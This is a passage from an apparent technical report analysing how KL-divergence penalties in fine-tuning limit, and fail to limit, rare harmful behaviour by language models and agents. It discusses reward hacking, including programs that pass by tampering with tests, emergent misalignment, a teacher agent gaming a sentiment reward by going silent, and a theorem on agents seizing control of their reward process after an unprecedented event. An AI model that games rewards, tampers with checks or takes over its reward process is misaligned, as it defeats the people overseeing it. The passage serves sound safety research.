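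They also cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that the misalignment spread beyond the narrow domain again after a small amount of further training without the penalty. A developer who later fine-tunes a protected model without the penalty may therefore lose the protection.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tried to make the penalty more selective by varying its weight during fine-tuning. Either a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations or another language model acting as a judge estimated how risky each batch of data was. As the estimated risk rose, the weight of the KL term increased and the weight of the ordinary training loss decreased.

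The adaptive method was tested by fine-tuning five models on 300 harmful examples. After plain fine-tuning, the models complied with about 97% of harmful test requests. With the adaptive method, they complied with 2 to 9%, depending on the model. A baseline with a fixed constraint brought the rate down to 4 to 14%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the adaptive weighting. The test favors any method that keeps the model close to its starting point, because the 300 examples contained nothing worth learning.

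The risk classifier runs only during training, which Goel and colleagues present as an advantage because it adds no overhead when the model is in use.

### The choice of reference model

Both defenses used a reference model that already behaved fairly well. Kaczér and colleagues state that they presume the original model is aligned. If the reference model had been misaligned, the same penalty would have helped preserve the misalignment.

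*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Mistral and Qwen models received safety training and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The further the fine-tuned models moved from the safety-trained versions, the more safety they lost, so staying close to that reference during the second stage was protective.

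During safety training, the reference was the model from before that training. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed an objective for this stage, FRPO, which rewards policies when other policies close to them in KL divergence also behave safely, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. In an ablation, they lowered β, which let the models move further from the reference. Up to a threshold, the models that moved further kept more of their safety after later fine-tuning. They attribute this to a strong penalty leaving training too little room to find a robust solution. The starting models also had weak safeguards, so a strong penalty kept the policy close to a model that needed to change.

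This ablation shows that a small divergence can't be treated as a sign of safety without considering what the reference model was like. It doesn't show that more divergence is generally safer, because it covered only the paper's own objective, and only divergences at which the models stayed helpful and their outputs stayed varied.

The formula for π* leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that 5% of a reference model's working programs contain a security flaw, and that the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests. The flaw doesn't affect the reward, so 5% of the working programs written by the best policy under the penalty still contain it. If training reduced the rate to 1%, the penalty would push it back up.

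### Tendencies and limits

The reduction in emergent misalignment is the best evidence among the benefits above that a KL penalty can make a model behave more safely, because the reduction appeared on questions unlike the training data. The stability results show only that a penalty can keep a model coherent. The forgetting results mostly support training on the model's own outputs, with or without a penalty.

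All of this evidence concerns how often a model does something under test conditions and doesn't establish that the model cannot do it. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, and a training penalty can only influence how large those probabilities are. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially with little KL divergence. With the penalty in place, about 16 in every thousand answers to general questions in the medical experiment were still misaligned.

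## From a measured divergence to the probability of a bad event

A measured KL divergence sets an upper limit on how often the policy can do something that the reference model rarely does. That limit applies only to the prompts used in the measurement, and for rare events it is higher than most people would guess.

### The event bound

Choose any event that depends only on the model's output, such as a reply containing a command that deletes backups. Write q for its probability under the reference model, p for its probability under the policy, and D for the KL divergence between the two models' full output distributions. Sorting outputs into "event" and "no event" discards information, and discarding information can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. This principle is the data-processing inequality, and here it gives

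p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ D

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to a language model's right and wrong answers. A decomposition in *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows why the inequality holds. D equals the left-hand side plus two nonnegative terms, one for how the policy redistributes probability among outputs with the event and one for how it redistributes probability among outputs without it.

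In the customer-service example from the last section, the policy that always sends the short polite reply is 1.2 nats from the reference model. Eliminating rude replies accounts for 0.105 nats of that, and shifting from full to short replies accounts for the other 1.1. Someone who knew only the total could not tell how much of it came from the change in rudeness, so the bound has to allow for the possibility that all of it did.

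Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the highest probability that the event could have under the policy.

| D, in nats | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

An event that the reference model produces once in a million outputs could occur about once in ten under a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference. At 13.8 nats, the natural log of a million, the event could be certain.

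Making an event much rarer under the reference model only slightly lowers the ceiling on its probability under the trained model. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the ceiling from 9.5% to 5.9%. The effect is small because the ceiling for rare events is very roughly D/log(1/q), where D is the KL divergence and q is the event's probability under the reference model, and the logarithm grows slowly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that under a fixed KL budget the ceiling for a rare action shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/q).

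Papers often use a simpler result, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between p and q to the square root of D/2. This bound is far too loose for rare events: at 0.1 nats, it allows a rise of 22 percentage points, but the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 1.2%.

The table gives worst cases, which a policy reaches only if it changes how often the event occurs and nothing else. Ordinary training also changes tone, length and layout, and Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the divergence without raising either the proxy reward or the true one. A divergence of ten nats may therefore be harmless. But when the reward depends only on whether the event happens, the optimal policy under penalized training is a worst case, because it rescales the probabilities of outputs with and without the event and leaves the proportions within each group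 unchanged.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, KL regularization "ensures they remain very unlikely". The table supports this only when D is small compared with log(1/q). Their experiment shows how much a policy can change within a modest budget. An agent based on the Mixtral language model played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A large enough reward outweighed a fixed penalty, so they capped the total divergence per conversation instead. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved partway toward this behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and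 85% with the 10-nat agent. By the event bound, a behavior that is certain at 20 nats could have had a base probability as low as about one in 500 million.

D in the table is the divergence for the whole output, so an average of 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer belongs in the 10-nat row. If D is an average over many prompts, then p and q are averages over the same prompts, and the event can be much more likely on a single prompt. For example, an average of 0.1 nats could consist of 13.8 nats on one prompt in 140 and zero on the rest, and 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain on that prompt.

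The reference probability q is usually harder to establish than D. If the reference model produces no instance of the event in 10,000 samples, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.03%. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the event's probability under the trained model could then be as high as 2.8%.

### A rare event that the KL curve misses

Suppose training raises the probability of some event from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. In a million runs the reference model would almost certainly never produce it, while the policy would produce it about 100 times. The smallest divergence that allows this change is

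0.0001 · log(100,000,000) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999) ≈ 0.0017 nats

A rise of 0.0017 nats would be invisible on a plot of divergence against training steps that runs up to 10 nats. Multiplying the event's probability by a hundred million adds so little to the divergence because KL divergence weights each log ratio by how often the policy produces the output. The log ratio here is large, at 18.4, but it applies to only one output in 10,000.

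Training software would probably not record even this small rise, because it estimates the divergence from samples. Suppose nothing else about the policy has changed. Each output without the event contributes −0.0001 to the k1 average, and each output with the event contributes 18.4. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no event, in which case the k1 estimate is slightly negative and the k3 estimate is 0.000000005.

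In a real run, other changes would also hide the signal. If the log ratio typically varied by 1 nat from one answer to the next, an assessor would need about 1.3 million samples to distinguish 0.0017 nats from zero. Looking for the event itself takes far fewer samples, provided that the assessor knows what to look for, because 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

### Limits on the likelihood ratio

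A likelihood-ratio cap limits how many times more probable any output may be under the policy than under the reference model. For 10 nats, the cap is e^10, or about 22,000. Under that cap, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 2.2%, and that of a one-in-a-billion event to at most 0.0022%. A KL divergence of 10 nats would allow the same two events to reach 76% and 52%.

The two limits differ because KL divergence is an average of log ratios, while a cap applies to each ratio separately. A policy whose ratios never exceed e^10 has a KL divergence of at most 10 nats, but a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats may exceed that cap by a large factor on some outputs.

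Rényi divergences are a family of measures that lie between the two, each with a number called its order. As the order approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and at infinite order it is the log of the largest ratio. The next table gives the highest probability that a one-in-a-million event could reach under each kind of limit.

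| Quantity limited | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.13% | 15% |
| Log of the largest ratio | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

Russo compares KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which carries the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 2. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a policy can give a rare action falls with the square root of the action's reference probability, much faster than under a KL limit. An assessor cannot calculate the stricter measures from a KL value, because two policies with the same KL divergence can have very different largest likelihood ratios to the reference. Some procedures cap the likelihood ratio while a model runs, but a KL penalty in training does not.

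### The ratio bound at the exact optimum

In theory, a KL penalty can still produce a likelihood-ratio cap, because the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. If the reward always lies between some minimum and some maximum, exp(r/β) is at most exp(maximum/β), and Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, is at least exp(minimum/β). Dividing one by the other gives

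π*(y | x) / ref(y | x) ≤ exp( (maximum − minimum) / β )

When the reward is between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. If only a one-in-a-million output earns the reward, its optimal probability is about 2.2%, which nearly reaches the bound.

With β = 0.01, the cap is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, far above the trillionfold increase that would make a one-in-a-trillion event certain. The main CANOPY run used β = 0.0001 with rewards of 0 and 1, which would make the exponent 10,000.

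The reward in this formula is the total for the whole output. If a task can go on indefinitely and earn reward at every step, the total has no maximum. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions that are equally likely under the reference model. One earns 1 each time, the other earns 0, and the task ends at a random moment. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action almost every time, nearly twice as often as the reference model does. A sequence of 15 rewarded actions is therefore more than 32,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and each further rewarded action nearly doubles that ratio.

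Putting k3 in the loss results in a penalty on KL(ref ‖ π), for which the bound does not hold. The optimal policy then has the form β · ref(y | x) / (λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the one-in-a-million output has a reward of 1, all other outputs have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, this policy gives the rare output a probability of about 90%. The intended penalty would have held it to 2.2%.

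### Why real training does not deliver the ratio bound

A nearly optimal policy need not satisfy the ratio bound. By the identity in the last section, a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) establishes the same for whole sequences of decisions. Suppose β is 0.1, the reward runs from 0 to 1, and training comes within 0.01 of the objective's maximum. The trained policy is then 0.1 nats from the optimal one. With the optimal policy in place of the reference model, the event bound allows an event with a probability of one in a million under the optimal policy to have a probability of up to 1.2% under the trained policy. With β = 0.01, the same shortfall would allow up to 9.5%.

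Developers usually do not know the shortfall either. Calculating it requires Z, and most of Z's value can come from a few outputs too rare to appear in any sample.

The derivation of the optimal policy also assumes that training can set the probability of each output separately. In a neural network, all the probabilities depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of answers that never appeared in training. A behavior that earns no reward can become more common because it resembles one that does. Kaczér and colleagues found a large side effect of this kind, emergent misalignment, after supervised fine-tuning.

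The training software computes the penalty only on outputs that the policy samples. The main CANOPY run made about 259,000 attempts across all its tasks. An output with a probability of one in a million would probably not have appeared among them, so the penalty would have had no direct effect on it.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The ratio bound requires a reward with a maximum, and many learned reward models have none. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers this case. It writes the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and examines whether keeping the KL divergence small also keeps the effect of the error small.

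The answer depends on how often the reference model's outputs get extremely high rewards. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The paper's first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

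The proof moves a little probability a long way. Pick a high threshold t and a number c. Scale up the probability of all values above t until together they have probability c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Values above t now occur with probability c/t and are each worth at least t, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / probability of exceeding t originally )

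The KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence levels off.

The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. In every row c is 10, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

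| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues then extend the theorem to language models. A model writes by appending tokens, and in RLHF the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some policy that chooses one token at a time, and its divergence stays within the bound the proof requires. They also prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, its average cannot move far while the KL divergence is small. Together, these results imply that if true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average proxy reward, almost no divergence from the reference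 model, and no more true utility than the reference model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might also raise true utility. A strictly heavy-tailed reward also leaves the penalized objective without an optimum, because Z is infinite for every β. No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, since a model with a limited context has only finitely many possible outputs. The theorem matters in practice if rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

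### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no maximum, the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because the factor exp(U/β) in the optimal policy equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the policy therefore favors high utility exactly as strongly as it would if the reward had no error, and the error's only harm is that some of the divergence goes toward increasing X instead of V.

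Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for answers with utility below −1 or above 1, and for answers in between it has a normally distributed error that averages zero. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But when someone selects only answers with extremely high proxy scores, nearly all of them come from the middle group, because only those answers can have large errors. Raising the threshold never brings average utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with these distributions it works out at 1. Either way, utility stops improving.)

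Experiments by Gao and colleagues support the same conclusion. They calculated that if the proxy's errors were well-behaved, independent noise, the true score would always rise with the proxy score. In their runs, the true score rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it fell because the errors were not independent of the true score, and that answers fooling the reward model tended to have features that made them worse.

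### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but an outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous. Since text from a chat model is closer than random tokens to what a reference model produces, they concluded that the scores probably had light tails.

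Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched automatically for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the average for ordinary Llama text, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. A catastrophic policy would need a far larger reward with a far smaller divergence.

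The measured tails therefore looked light, but the tests covered only two models, both from 2024 or earlier, and the search reached only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising a proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates extreme values without changing the ranking of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to increase this score and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With a KL penalty, the proxy score kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order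 2 to 10, the stronger model's score levelled off instead.

A second experiment trained a policy to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was given raw tokens without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. This suggests that training can lead a policy into a heavy tail that ordinary sampling would miss, although few developers would pass raw tokens to a reward model this way. The comparison also favors the Rényi penalties because it uses the same β for both. For orders above 1, the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β makes the Rényi penalty at least as strong.

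Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that it can introduce its own error when the real objective is heavy-tailed. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses. Agents that earn 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing already have a bounded reward, so the heavy-tail theorem does not apply to them. Their reward can still be wrong, because a program that passes by tampering with the tests earns the same 1 as a program that works. If tampering has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, the event bound allows it in up to 9.5% of outputs at a divergence of 1 nat.

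## Unfamiliar prompts and long agent runs

The KL divergence in a training log is an average over the training prompts. Deployed agents receive different prompts, in different proportions, and may run much longer than any training rollout. Either difference can make the divergence hundreds or thousands of times larger, even with the same weights.

### The same weights on different prompts

Suppose that one training prompt in 100,000 asks the model to repair a live database. On those prompts the policy diverges from the reference model by 1,000 nats, and on all others the two models are identical. The average divergence in training is

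0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 nats

A hosting company then deploys the model, and 20% of the prompts it receives are about live databases. The average divergence in deployment is

0.2 × 1,000 = 200 nats

These figures are illustrative. Only a long output could reach 1,000 nats, for example one of 20,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each.

In principle, the penalty discourages such a divergence even when the prompts are rare. At β = 0.1, it would subtract 100 units of reward for each database prompt. But the training software can apply the penalty only when it samples a database prompt, and a training set of 31,000 prompts, about the number Ouyang and colleagues used, has only a 27% chance of containing one. The policy's behavior on database prompts would then be mostly a side effect of updates for other prompts.

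If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in training, the average divergence in deployment is at most c times the average in training. In the database example, c is 20,000. If deployment includes a kind of prompt that never occurred in training, c is infinite and the training average gives no limit. Agents often meet such prompts because the web pages, files and error messages they read become part of the context for the next token.

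### Adding up the divergence over a rollout

In a rollout, the agent's actions alternate with observations from its environment, such as tool results. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the actions and o₁, o₂ and so on for the observations. The probability of the whole rollout under the policy is

π(a₁) · env(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) · env(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) · …

Under the reference model it is the same product with ref in place of π. The environment's factors are identical in both, because a database returns the same rows for a given query whichever model wrote it. Dividing one product by the other cancels them, and the log of the result is a sum over the agent's own actions:

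log( π(rollout) / ref(rollout) ) = Σ log( π(aₜ | hₜ) / ref(aₜ | hₜ) )

Here hₜ is everything in the context before action t. Averaging over the policy's rollouts gives the chain rule for trajectory divergence:

KL of the whole rollout = average of Σ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ref(· | hₜ) )

The same rule applies when each action is a single token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the rule for ordinary text, where the divergence between two models over a whole sequence is the expected sum of their next-token divergences.

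The cancellation fails if the environment responds differently to the two models even when they take identical actions, as a website might if it detected one of them. Even when the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, the environment still affects the total divergence because it helps determine which contexts the agent reaches. The same policy can therefore have a small trajectory divergence with one set of tools and a large one with another.

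Suppose, again for illustration, that the policy diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.002 nats per token. The divergence is then 1 nat for a 500-token answer and 200 nats for a rollout in which the agent writes 100,000 tokens. Tokens the agent only reads do not count. At 1 nat, the event bound limits an event with a reference probability of one in a million to a probability of at most 9.5% under the policy. At 200 nats, it would allow even an event with a reference probability of one in 10⁸⁶ to become certain.

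The reference probability in that bound must also be calculated over the whole rollout. If the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a backup at each of 1,000 steps, its chance of doing so during the run is about one in a thousand.

Averaging KL divergence per token can also make a serious change look small. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8 nats. If an agent makes one such decision and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model, its trajectory divergence is 13.8 nats for a run of any length, but the average per token shrinks as the run gets longer.

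| Tokens written by the agent | Total at 0.002 nats per token | Average per token from one 13.8-nat decision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 nat | 0.028 nats |
| 10,000 | 20 nats | 0.0014 nats |
| 100,000 | 200 nats | 0.00014 nats |

The middle column assumes that the rate stays at 0.002 nats throughout, but training logs can't be used to verify this for runs longer than those in training. CANOPY's leaderboard runs, for example, had nearly twice the token budget of its training rollouts. Late in a long run, the context may contain old error messages, abandoned plans and the agent's own mistakes. Training may have included few contexts like that, and the two models could differ either more or less in them.

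There is some evidence that very long contexts change models' behavior. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested four models on harmful multi-step tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5's stayed high. Random padding is not much like an agent's real history, and some models also got worse at harmless tasks, so the shifts may reflect general confusion as much as weaker safeguards. Still, tests on short prompts would have underestimated GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate in these long contexts and overestimated Grok 4 Fast's.

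### Closeness to an imitator

A limit on trajectory divergence is only as useful as the reference model. Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) studied reference models that are imitators, meaning models trained to predict what trusted people would do. Pretrained language models and models fine-tuned on human-written answers are both imitators.

Training an imitator reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), which is an average over what people do. The imitator is penalized heavily for giving a low probability to something people often do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning restrains KL(agent ‖ imitator), which is an average over what the agent does. Neither quantity limits KL(agent ‖ people), which is the one that matters for safety.

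Suppose a model is trained to imitate people who never wipe a disk without asking, but it gives this action a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the model imitates them very closely. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability to 0.1. The resulting agent's divergence from the imitator is only 0.37 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent's divergence from the people can be infinite even when the other two divergences are arbitrarily small.

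In a situation unlike anything in its training data, a model trained to imitate people should spread probability over many possible actions, including some that people would never take, because the data are not enough to determine what people would do. Reinforcement learning can then make whichever of those actions earns the most reward common.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise using an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of all possible computer programs and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

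The theorem concerns an agent with a utility function U, the score that it tries to maximize, and an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible utility, as forecast by the predictor's own model of the world, and whose divergence from the imitator over the entire remaining run is less than

( K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d ) · log 2

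Here v is the utility that the policy has to exceed, ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for some fixed code. (The published formula divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms that gives a looser bound, which is also true.)

The proof compares pairs of programs.

1. Take any program that predicts what people do. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to pursuing U.
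2. The twin needs n extra bits of code, where n is the sum in brackets above. Its starting weight is therefore about 2⁻ⁿ times the original's, or more.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the U-pursuing policy gives it.
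5. The log of the ratio between that policy and the imitator is then at most n · log 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

If the switch took 20 bits, it would add at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence, however long the agent then acted. The agent also does not have to cause E. By the chain rule, copying the imitator exactly adds no KL divergence, so an agent can wait for something new to happen without using any of its KL budget.

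More training data hardly helps. It affects the bound only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the situation to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the limit. This is a safety problem only if near-maximal utility is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a capable agent could secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. If so, a limit on divergence would prevent this only if it were tight enough to exclude near-optimal policies.

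How tight that is depends on numbers missing from the theory. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, covering the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but give no value. A budget of 200 nats, which the agent in the earlier example reached after 100,000 tokens, would cover about 290 bits. Program length also does not reflect running time, so the twin can switch to an exhaustive search that no real computer could finish. A neural network trained by gradient descent does not keep a weight for every possible program, and its behavior in new situations has to be tested experimentally.

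They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. They also examine a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under that limit, only actions that maximize utility become more likely, even if the reference model perfectly copies the people it imitates. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference model.

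### An experiment with an enforced budget

The Mixtral experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher drifted towards silence, tested this reasoning. The untuned Mixtral base model was the reference and also played the student, while a separate model scored the sentiment of each reply. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues built the limit of 10 or 20 nats into the policy's architecture. For each token, the agent's network output changes to Mixtral's probabilities and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software then mixed the resulting distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount. After the token was chosen, the software deducted from the budget the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under Mixtral. The limit rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million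 of 6 million training steps.

The agents used much of their KL budget in their first few replies. When the teacher sent an empty message, the student tended to send an empty reply. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. The 20-nat agent also changed the transcript from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and therefore more reward. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that change.

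GPT-3.5-turbo usually rated the base model's teaching above either agent's. It also compared the two agents with each other and judged which transcripts were more complex or unpredictable.

| Pair | Better teacher behavior | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
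| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The results come from three training runs at 20 nats and three at 10. A fourth run at 10 nats earned much less reward than the others, and the team discarded it as insufficiently optimized.

The software enforced the budget, so a weak penalty cannot explain the outcome. The flawed reward favored silence, and the reference model gave silence enough probability to keep the agent within the budget. Cohen and colleagues point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the human conversations that Mixtral had learned to imitate. They did not check this against Mixtral's training data, which may include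 blank worksheets and dialogue templates that make a silent "Teacher:" less unusual than it seems.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents were silent in about the same proportion of turns as before, and the 20-nat agents in a larger one. Silence should have become less frequent if the average divergence per token determined how strange the behavior looked. Switching to silence used the same amount of divergence regardless of the chat's length, so a longer chat gave the agents more turns in which to benefit from it. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

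The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, a reinforcement learning agent redirected an imitator to a simple behavior that people would rarely show, with little divergence from the imitator. The theory also requires that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they can be described as maximizing the reward. The experiment did not test that step, because silence, which was probably the best strategy, was simple for an unrelated reason. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak to show the full predicted failure. Their analysis applies less directly when the reference model has already been through reinforcement learning, because it is then no longer a pure imitator. It does not apply to the many agent training recipes that omit the KL penalty.

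### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns.

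Suppose three hypotheses remain. They give "restore the backup" probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and "wipe the disk" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, which is 0.8 for restoring the backup and 0 for wiping the disk. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it takes no action and asks a person what to do.

As long as the true description of the people is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people, and it can never do anything that they would never do. If the true description was among the candidates at the start and the rule for keeping hypotheses is generous enough, the true description stays in the set with high probability. The probability of asking for help also falls towards zero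 over time.

This solves the problem with the reference model but not the problem with the KL budget. If the people themselves take a harmful action once in a million times, the event bound still allows a policy 10 nats away from them to take it 76% of the time. The guarantee is strongest for actions that people never take.

Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator for a language model. The exact version requires too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions.

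On the forum LessWrong, readers of the work by Cohen and colleagues discussed a different drawback. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do things people cannot do, and then needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from past normal behavior too. The counterargument was that rewards can be extrapolated further than behavior can. A person might confidently reward an agent for curing malaria even if the cure required steps no one would have thought of.

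Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit what an agent achieves. They claim only that their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier badly misidentify it. The commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales, because a transcript that looks normal token by token may look very odd when summarized. The silent teacher might fail such a test, though the commenter noted that someone would have to try it.

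### From chat to agent tasks

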